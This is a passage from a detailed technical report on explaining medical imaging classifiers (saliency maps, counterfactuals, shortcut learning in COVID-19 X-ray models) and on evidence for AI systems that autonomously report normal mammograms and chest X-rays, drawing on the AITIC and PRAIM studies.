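DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a method that avoids this problem by following a longer path. It starts with a COVID-negative reference image x′ and blends it step by step into the patient's image x. At each step it calculates the gradient, and it multiplies the result by the difference between the two images at that pixel. It then averages over many reference images:

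importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The fraction α runs from 0 (the reference image) to 1 (the patient's image). Some of the resulting maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted left-right markers, arrows from the journal figures, the corners of the image or the diaphragm, none of which a radiologist uses to diagnose COVID-19.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is probably the most common method in medical imaging. It uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of individual pixels. That layer contains a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map k a weight, which is the average gradient of the disease score over the Z cells of that map:

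wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k in the cell at row i and column j. The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the disease remains:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose one feature map responds to hazy lung tissue and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to metal markers and has a weight of 2. A grid cell over the lung with a haze strength of 4 gets a heat of 0.5 × 4 = 2. A grid cell in the corner with a marker strength of 3 gets a heat of 2 × 3 = 6, so the corner is the brightest part of the heatmap.

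Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray. In the network both experiments used, a 224 by 224 pixel image yields a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. So Grad-CAM can indicate the lower left lung, but it can't trace the edge of a small tumour.

### Counterfactual images and edited X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues also used counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of an input that show what would have changed a model's output. They made these with CycleGAN, a method that trains two image-generating networks together. Generator G turns COVID-negative X-rays into images that resemble positive ones, and generator F does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to produce images that those networks classify as real.

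With only that goal, G could replace the patient's chest with any convincing positive image. The training therefore adds a penalty whenever a conversion there and back fails to restore the original:

cycle loss = average of |F(G(X)) − X| + average of |G(F(Y)) − Y|

X is a negative image and Y is a positive one. The penalty favours generators that preserve the patient's anatomy and change only the features that distinguish the two groups. Comparing the images before and after conversion shows those features.

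The generators made the lungs hazier to turn a negative image positive, which fits how COVID-19 looks to a radiologist. They also added or removed left-right markers and changed the brightness along the edges of the image. The generators learned from the two sets of images without any input from the classifiers, so the changes show what classifiers could use, not necessarily what they do use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on the altered images, and the predictions reliably switched. This shows that the classifiers responded to something the generators had changed, but not whether it was the markers.

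The researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's score rose by 13.85 in log odds. This raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%, although the patient's lungs had not changed. The positive image's score fell by 5.63, but its probability stayed near 99%, so the model was also relying on other features of that image. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, also raised the score.

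DeGrave and colleagues infer, without measuring it directly, that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease. About half of the performance failed to carry over to new hospitals, and some of the remainder could also come from shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex at a new hospital, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If sick patients everywhere are more likely to be X-rayed from the front, the beam's direction would raise the score on the external test as well.

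### Whether the map depends on the model

A heatmap can look convincing even if it depends little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the resulting maps with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing about its task, so its map should look different. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them. If a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those heatmaps could not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

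Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer and produces sharp pictures, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised every layer. With Integrated Gradients, the predecessor of the method that DeGrave and colleagues used, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an untrained edge detector and got similar-looking pictures. A doctor who sees ribs and lung borders in a heatmap may be looking at the edges in the X-ray.

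In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran the random-weight test on eight methods using chest X-rays. Five failed on images of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and two failed on images of pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed again, but so did Guided Backpropagation. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Arun and colleagues set a threshold for passing, which Adebayo and colleagues did not. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Anyone who calls a method "faithful" therefore needs to specify which test it passed.

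Arun and colleagues also trained two copies of the same network from different random starting points and compared their maps for the same pneumothorax images. The most consistent method averaged 0.643 and the least consistent 0.176, where 1 means the maps are identical. Two copies of a network designed to outline the disease scored 0.976. Some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between the networks, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different features. Either way, a developer who retrains a model after checking it has to check it again.

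### Whether the map finds the disease

Many medical papers show heatmaps as evidence that a network has located the disease. Arun and colleagues scored such heatmaps against experts' markings using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the highlighted pixels cover the disease and little else.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight saliency methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
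| Average position of the disease in earlier images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The middle row is a single map used for every patient, made without using the X-ray. It still scored higher than seven of the eight methods on pneumonia. XRAI was the best at locating disease but failed the random-weight test on both sets of images, so a map can agree with the experts and still poorly reflect how the network that produced it works.

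Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group outlined it again as a human benchmark. The study scored overlap as intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline

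It also counted a "hit" whenever the hottest point of the map fell inside the reference outline. This measure is lenient, since one map of fluid around the lung counted as a hit with an IoU of 0.078.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap was on average about a quarter worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from such a coarse grid. For lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% worse. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. *Comparing Radiologists' Gaze and Saliency Maps Generated by Interpretability Methods* (Lanfredi, 2022) offers some further support for heatmaps. The study used eye-tracking data from five radiologists and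 found that, on one measure, the maps resembled a radiologist's gaze about as closely as radiologists' gazes resembled each other.

Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that Saporta and colleagues concluded heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. That conclusion is sound, but a heatmap may localise disease poorly either because it misrepresents the network or because it correctly shows that the network relies on something else. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know which. Their networks detected support devices such as tubes with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases. A heatmap that highlights a metal token in the corner of an X-ray would fail every localisation test, but it would help a developer who is looking for shortcuts.

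### Three positions on explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. She shows a photograph of a husky whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. She recommends models whose own calculations people can follow. For images, that could be a network that compares parts of a new picture with stored examples and adds up the similarities. She also disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

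The chest X-ray experiments partly support Rudin's proposal. If a network had to display the stored example it had matched to produce a COVID-19 score, and the example was a metal marker, the developer would see the problem at once. A shortcut spread over the whole image is harder to display. Most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, perhaps because of differences in image processing that have no recognisable shape. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a logistic regression, which failed at new hospitals too. This isn't a fair test of Rudin's proposal because, although the model was simple, its inputs were 1,024 features that no radiologist could have named, produced by a network trained on everyday photographs.

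Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam object to explanations of single cases for a different reason. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that a heatmap leaves the hardest part to the doctor, who has to guess how the model used the highlighted region. People tend to assume that it relied on the same features they would have. The paper compares AI with drugs that doctors prescribe on the evidence of clinical trials without fully understanding how the drugs work. In its authors' view, developers may use explanations to troubleshoot and audit models, but regulators shouldn't make explainability a condition of clinical use. They argue that thorough validation, inside and outside the original hospital, serves patients more directly.

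Both Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues saw performance drop at other hospitals before they had explained the classifiers' predictions. But some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so this kind of validation can miss them. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube would do well at any hospital where the test images come from treated patients. In an emergency department, it could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who had no tube yet. A test on untreated patients would expose this, but someone would first have to suspect that the network relied on the tube.

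DeGrave and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Ghassemi's group on regulation, and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical deployment. They want to use it to audit models before release, because external testing can miss shortcuts that exist at both sites. In their own study, heatmaps helped them notice the markers, but they confirmed that the model relied on the markers by swapping them. In Zech's study, people found the reversed black and white by looking through the X-rays.

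Ghassemi's objection to explaining single cases matters less in unsupervised use, where no doctor reads the explanations. The experiments still suggest that regulators should require an audit for shortcuts, but the evidence should come from controlled changes, such as swapping a marker or rebalancing the hospitals, rather than from heatmaps. Controlled changes provide causal evidence, which driving standards also require. But these changes can only test for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, so external validation is still necessary.

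### Shortcut research in 2025 and 2026

Heatmaps are still in routine use. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, list saliency maps, Grad-CAM and counterfactual images among the usual ways of making imaging models more trustworthy. In *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier with nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps. They gave the maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5 but noticed attention to image artefacts in 9% of them. The true share may be higher, because the review included only correctly classified images, and a shortcut that causes errors would be more likely to show up in misclassified ones. Adebayo and colleagues also found the plausibility of such maps to be misleading.

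Researchers now look for shortcuts in foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images, often together with the radiologists' reports, and then adapted to many tasks. They often use probes, small classifiers that predict a fact, such as an image's source, from the large network's internal activity. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) uses probes alongside ordinary accuracy tests. It warns that training on reports could make shortcuts worse, since a hospital's images and reports may both reflect its local habits. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines one such model. Like Zech's hospital-recognition test, probes can show that a network contains information about the hospital, but not that it uses that information to diagnose.

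Counterfactual images come closer to showing which features a model uses. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a free tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray, and uses it to test for a suspected shortcut unrelated to the hospital. Many models learn to predict several diseases at once, and diseases often occur together, so a model may treat signs of one as evidence of another. For example, an enlarged heart often accompanies fluid around the lungs. If adding only the enlarged heart also raises the score for fluid, the model is probably treating the heart's size as a sign of fluid. The experiments indicated that leading models may take this kind of shortcut. External validation would be unlikely to catch it, because the same diseases tend to occur together at every hospital.

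Other work tries to detect shortcuts before training or prevent them during it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors, networks that each respond to one known shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate a dataset's COVID-positive images from the negatives, with an AUC well away from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. Detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset built by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from BIMCV, the Valencian archive that supplied the positives for DeGrave's Spanish dataset. Models trained on the Spanish dataset still failed elsewhere, so combining well-made archives may itself create a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares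 methods that train a network to keep information about the disease separate from information about a confounder such as the scanner. Developers have to name the confounder before they can use these methods.

Concept-based models are the main attempt to build Rudin's kind of interpretability into image networks. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained networks to predict features that a doctor would name, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then to grade arthritis from those features alone. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and a doctor could correct a wrong feature and see the grade change. IDx-DR uses its lesion detectors in much the same way. These models could still learn shortcuts, because the part that detects bone spurs is itself a neural network and could learn to recognise the hospital. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds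 in bird photographs, their models lost much of their accuracy, though less than ordinary ones did.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature means one thing. It doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid and colleagues applied the method to MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports, and found features for pacemakers, tubes, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. A developer worried about the chest-tube shortcut could switch off the tube feature and see whether the diagnosis changes. But the researchers got mixed results when they adjusted features to change what MAIRA-2 wrote, so a feature's label isn't yet a dependable guide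 to what the feature does.

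## Mammograms and chest X-rays reported as normal with no radiologist

Developers still can't reliably explain why an image network reached a particular result. Those who want to remove the radiologist have instead limited which results the software may issue alone. The software issues normal reports only for scans it rates as clearly normal, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for a chest X-ray product of this kind in 2022, and Vara obtained it for a mammogram product in September 2026.

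Automated reporting of normal scans is attractive because radiologists spend much of their time on healthy people. European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal, according to Vara. Radiologists are scarce, and several countries are extending screening to younger and older women.

### Leaving only the clear cases to the software

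The operating point is the score below which a scan counts as clearly normal. If a healthy woman's scan scores above it, radiologists read the scan and can still clear her. But if the scan of a woman with cancer scores below it, she receives a normal result and no radiologist sees her images. The operating point therefore has to be low enough to make such misses rare, even if that leaves radiologists with many healthy women's scans to read.

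Software can be useful for reporting normal scans without matching a radiologist on every scan. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective analysis of mammograms from the German screening programme. When the software read every mammogram alone, its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, both below the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. When it reported the clearly normal cases on its own and assisted radiologists with the rest, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%.

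The software saves more work if a screening programme accepts more cancers among the unread scans. An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, used software that scored mammograms from 1 to 10. Leaving scores of 1 and 2 unread would have cut the radiologists' workload by 17%, with 1% of the cancers among the unread scans. Raising the limit to 5 would have cut the workload by 47% but left 7% of the cancers unread.

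### The AITIC trial

The best direct test of the design is a Spanish trial called AITIC. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 31,301 women who attended routine screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Some had ordinary mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version that shows the breast in thin slices.

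Every examination went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, a commercial program called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without being read by a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

The AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without it, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6–24.4%). It also recalled roughly 220 more women for further tests, raising the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (9.0–20.6%). The researchers had set a limit of 5% on this relative increase beforehand, so the AI strategy failed that part of the test.

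OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives enough detail to work out where the cancers were.

| | Scores 1–7, unread in the AI strategy | Scores 8–10, read twice with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 19,917 | 11,384 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found by both strategies | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Cancers found only by standard reading | 11 | 13 | 24 |
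| Cancers found only by the AI strategy | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| All known cancers | 11 | 241 | 252 |

The gain in cancer detection came entirely from the examinations that radiologists read. Among those, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 13 that standard reading found, a net gain of 41. It missed another 11 that standard reading found among the examinations no radiologist read, which reduced the overall gain to 30. A programme could therefore keep the full gain of 41 by using AI to help with the suspicious scans while radiologists continued to read the others.

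That would require 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. Whether it would be worth the effort depends on what the radiologists would otherwise do. Leaving the scans unread might well save lives if they used the time to examine women with symptoms who now wait weeks, but it would save money instead if the programme employed fewer radiologists.

ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). The count of 11 leaves out another 13 cancers that radiologists using the software failed to detect, so the AI strategy missed 24 in total. The company's claim that the missed cancers were probably subtle is better supported, since 91% of them were detected by only one of the two standard readers. Its page also states that Transpara is not certified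 for autonomous use.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, although these made up less than half of the total. That is about one known cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 unread mammograms. The software may be weaker on tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see more in tomosynthesis images and so have caught cancers that would have gone unnoticed on a flat mammogram. The numbers are too small to settle the question, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't assume that the overall miss rate applies to it.

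### Why a 99.9% success rate can mislead

Developers often describe the safety of unread scans by their negative predictive value (NPV), the share of normal results that are correct:

NPV = healthy people called normal ÷ everyone called normal

In AITIC, 19,906 of the 19,917 unread examinations had no known cancer, so the negative predictive value (NPV) was 99.94%. Almost any method has a high NPV in screening because so few women have cancer. If 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer, a program that called every scan normal would have an NPV of 99.4%.

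The following invented example has 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer.

| Method | Scans called normal | Cancers among them | NPV | Share of all cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every scan normal | 10,000 | 60 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Call 6,000 scans normal at random | 6,000 | 36 | 99.4% | 60% |
| Mediocre model | 6,000 | 6 | 99.9% | 10% |
| Good model | 6,000 | 2 | 99.97% | 3.3% |

The first method misses every cancer and the last misses one in 30, yet their NPVs differ by less than 0.6 percentage points. The last column is a better guide because it doesn't improve just because the disease is rare. In AITIC, 11 of the 252 known cancers (4.4%) were in the unread group. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be half that or almost twice as high.

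### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a normal screening result but before the next scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after the scan, while others were already there but the readers missed them. A screening method that misses more cancers should eventually lead to more interval cancers, which matter most to patients because they have often grown large enough to cause symptoms.

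AITIC can't compare interval cancers between its strategies because of its paired design. Suppose the software gave a woman with cancer a score of 3 and a radiologist in the standard strategy noticed the tumour. Under the AI strategy alone, her cancer might have appeared as a lump a year later, at her next screening, or much later. The trial would record the AI strategy's miss, but the trial doctors would recall and treat her, preventing any interval cancer that might have followed. A tumour that both strategies missed could still become an interval cancer, but it would count equally against both.

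Pairing tests the two strategies on the same cancers, so chance differences between groups of women can't distort the result. But it leaves doubt about whether finding the extra cancers helped the women who had them. The AI strategy detected 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, but only 10.1% more invasive cancers. Some carcinomas in situ never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. A fall in interval cancers would be evidence that at least some of the extra detections had prevented harm.

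A randomised trial can look for that fall because each woman is screened with only one strategy. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. That is about 82 women against 93, so even a trial this large had few interval cancers to compare. epocrates reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, at the same specificity of 98.5%.

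MASAI doesn't show that scans can safely go unread, because one radiologist still read those with low scores. Autonomous reporting still requires measuring how safe it is to leave those scans unread.

### Vara's certification and the study behind it

Vara's certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read every examination that the software doesn't report as normal. In AITIC, two radiologists read these examinations, so a programme that used one might not get the same increase in detection. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) notes that Vara has not named the organisation that assessed the product, and that national guidelines will determine whether programmes may use it.

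Vara calls its study PRAIM "an important evidence base" for the certification. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Vara's software tagged some examinations as "normal" and alerted radiologists when they were about to clear a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every scan, so PRAIM tested AI-supported reading rather than the mode Vara has now certified. MedTech Dive reports that Vara paid for the study.

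Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6%. That estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction, since the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for scans tagged "normal" and then switched to other software for difficult ones. This left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. They tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

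The paper also estimates what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI group, which were 59.4% of that group's total. The AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6% higher, and its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower. This estimate is the closest PRAIM comes to testing autonomous reporting. It leaves the control group unchanged and subtracts only the 20 cancers, out of the AI group's 1,679, that radiologists found in scans tagged "normal".

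The true number is probably higher, partly because of the tag itself. Radiologists found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 tagged scans when neither of them used the AI viewer (25 in 107,164), but only 0.13 per 1,000 when at least one did (20 in 154,891). Chance or differences between the groups could explain this. So could a "normal" tag making radiologists less careful, as wrong suggestions did in the experiments on automation bias. Eisemann and colleagues say that the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. If it does, supervised use undercounts the cancers that autonomous use would miss. Interval cancers could reveal more of them, but the paper leaves these to a follow-up two to three years later.

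AITIC took place in one screening unit, while PRAIM covered 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that its software, Vara, can work with varied equipment. But the direct evidence on unread scans comes from a competing product, Transpara, and we can infer little about the right threshold for Vara from one that is safe for Transpara.

### How quickly monitoring could notice missed cancers

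Vara attributes the certification more to ATMON, the monitoring system, than to its model. ATMON returns a site to full radiologist reading when the site's equipment or results move outside set limits. It tracks equipment changes, cancer detection rates, recall rates, system faults and unusual daily results, and it sets each site's operating point. Vara presents this as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require.

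Screening software may need its threshold set separately for each site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's mammography software ran in the background at 12 NHS sites and processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The live images differed enough from the earlier test images that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. Without that trial run, the sites might have started with a threshold that sent the wrong scans to radiologists.

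ATMON could detect a change like this quickly. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month. If the software normally closes 60% of scans there and a new machine pushes the share to 65%, a simple statistical test would probably detect the change within about nine days. That would be a good reason to have radiologists read the scans until someone had investigated, even though the change wouldn't show that the software had missed any cancers.

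Missed cancers take much longer to show up in the detection rate. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the same site would find about 12 a month, and chance alone would regularly produce months with anything from 6 to 19. A rough formula gives the number of cancers a site would have to expect before a fall in detection became clear:

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.84 × √(1 − f)) ÷ f)²

Here f is the fraction of normally detected cancers that the site has begun to miss. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall in the detection rate. The calculation assumes that the site's normal detection rate is known exactly.

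| Fall in cancers detected | Cancers normally expected in the period | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | Under 2 months |
| 30% | 61 | 5 months |
| 10% | About 600 | 4 years |
| 5% | About 2,400 | 17 years |

The last row is the most relevant to autonomous reporting. If the software in AITIC had missed 22 cancers in the unread group instead of 11, the number detected would have fallen by only about 5%. So the number of women wrongly sent home without a radiologist's check could double at one site, and the detection rate might not show it for many years. Monthly checks wouldn't solve this, because frequent testing produces more false alarms unless the limits are widened.

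Combining data from several sites helps detect a fault they all share. Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If all of them used autonomous reporting and a faulty update caused a 5% fall everywhere, the combined numbers could show it after about seven weeks. But a fault confined to one hospital's new machine, the kind of problem site monitoring is supposed to catch, would not be visible in the combined numbers.

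These times also leave out the wait for a diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues allowed at least 200 days after each screening because finalizing the record of a cancer can take months. Interval cancers can take even longer, up to two years where women are screened every second year. Neither of Vara's announcements states ATMON's limits or how long it would take to detect a given rise in missed cancers, so outsiders can't judge how much protection it offers. Its automatic return to full reading is sensible, but protects only the women screened after the alarm.

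A long delay makes it more important to investigate individual misses properly. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång, one of the MASAI researchers, says her team is reviewing the trial's interval cancers to see which ones were visible on the original scan. For an unread mammogram, the same review could show whether the software missed a visible tumour or no reader could have seen it. The programme would need to keep the image, the score, the threshold and the software version. The version matters because the software can change during a study, as it did in PRAIM, when Vara updated its AI models three times.

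### Chest X-rays and the meaning of "normal"

In breast screening, the software looks for one disease in women who mostly feel well. A chest X-ray can show a collapsed lung, pneumonia, a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and the patient usually has a medical reason for having one. To report the X-ray as normal, the software has to rule out every abnormality that would matter, so a program that detects pneumonia perfectly but can't recognise a tumour would still be unsafe for this purpose.

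Oxipit's ChestLink was the first product with European certification to report chest X-rays autonomously when it finds no abnormality. In 2023, the Danish radiologist Louis Plesner and colleagues published a test of it on hospital patients. According to *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the software's sensitivity was above 99%, while the radiologists' original reports had detected 93.5% of critical abnormalities. This high sensitivity limited how much work the software could save. About 28% of the X-rays were normal and the software identified 28% of those, so it could have reported only about 8% of all the X-rays by itself.

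Plesner's group tested another commercial program in 2024. It could also clear a useful share of X-rays at high sensitivity, but its mistakes were on average more serious for the patient than the radiologists' mistakes. A low miss rate can therefore make a program look safer than it is, because the remaining errors may be ones a radiologist would be unlikely to make.

Schalekamp and colleagues examined those remaining errors in detail. They used Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a program designed to find abnormalities, on 1,670 X-rays that two Dutch hospitals had taken in October 2016. Three chest radiologists sorted the X-rays by how serious the findings were. The program gives ten kinds of abnormality a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers turned these into a measure of normality:

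normality = 100 − highest abnormality score

If the highest score is 12, for a possible nodule, the X-ray has a normality of 88. The measure does not cover diseases outside the ten categories. The researchers compared the manufacturer's default threshold with a more conservative one.

| X-rays the software called normal | Conservative threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal according to the radiologists | 254 | 442 |
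| Clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 314 | 753 |
| Share of the hospitals' X-rays that could go unread | 15% | 36% |

At the conservative threshold, the software identified 53% of the normal X-rays and missed 4 of 501 urgent findings. Three of the four were debatable. One was a lymph node already known from an earlier scan. The other two were a small area of possible infection and suspected minor scarring from tuberculosis, and not all three radiologists had considered them urgent. The fourth was a mass at the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists had classified as urgent and a CT scan confirmed.

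The mass shows how a fixed list of abnormalities can fail. The software checks for widening of the central part of the chest only in its upper section, which the researchers suspect is why it missed the mass. Lowering the threshold for the ten existing scores might not have helped much if none of them responded to a mass in that position. The developer would have to train the software to recognise such masses, or add a runtime monitor that detects when an X-ray contains something unfamiliar.

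The paper's NPV depends on which findings count as disease. For the same 314 X-rays, it is 98% if only urgent and critical findings count, 94% if clinically relevant findings also count, and 81% if every finding counts.

The researchers also chose the conservative threshold using the same X-rays they used to test it, so it might do worse at another hospital. Removing 15% of the X-rays would save less than 15% of the radiologists' time, because normal images are quick to read. The same was true of mammograms in PRAIM, where scans tagged "normal" made up 59% of the AI group but, judging by the averages, only about 46% of the reading time.

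### A British proposal

The United Kingdom has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and some 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026). They propose that AI should report normal chest X-rays by itself, and that the treating doctor could ask a radiologist for a second opinion. British medical radiation rules currently forbid this because they require a human to sign off each report.

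Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on what "normal" means before anyone uses such a system. An enlarged heart might be an old and stable finding in one patient and an important new one in another, and some changes are expected after an operation. Plesner's group distinguished normal X-rays from "unremarkable" ones with minor findings, and a hospital that accepts the broader category can automate more reports. The definition also affects test results, so one program can look safer or more useful than another even if both give identical results on the same X-rays.

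Even a correct normal report can mislead a doctor. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray shows nothing. A radiologist who reads the referral may recommend one, but software that processes only the image can't take the patient's history or symptoms into account. A doctor who reads "no abnormality" could then stop investigating too soon. A hospital could reduce this risk by sending X-rays from such patients to a radiologist, whatever score the software gives them.

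Nash and colleagues suggest monitoring the system by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal. This should work better for chest X-rays than for mammograms. In the Dutch study, 15 of the 314 X-rays that the software called normal had a relevant or urgent finding, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 48 such misses. In AITIC, there was only about one known cancer for every 2,000 unread mammograms. A breast-screening programme would learn more from the same number of readings if it chose scans that scored just below the threshold, though it might then miss cancers that the software scores very low.

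Removing the normal X-rays would also leave radiologists with a longer run of difficult cases. They might lose their sense of what a normal chest looks like, and trainees would get less practice in recognising one. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the radiologists' lists, which would also provide the audit sample. Patients may be harder to persuade, since 80% of people in a survey Nash and colleagues cite supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

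### Objections from American radiologists

In a joint letter to the FDA in 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America argued that it was too early to authorise autonomous AI in radiology. They worried that algorithms often do worse on patients and scanners unlike those in their training data. They also doubted that the FDA could assure the safety of such products without more rigorous testing and surveillance. They wanted doctors to gain wider experience with supervised AI first. The letter predates AITIC, PRAIM and both European certifications.

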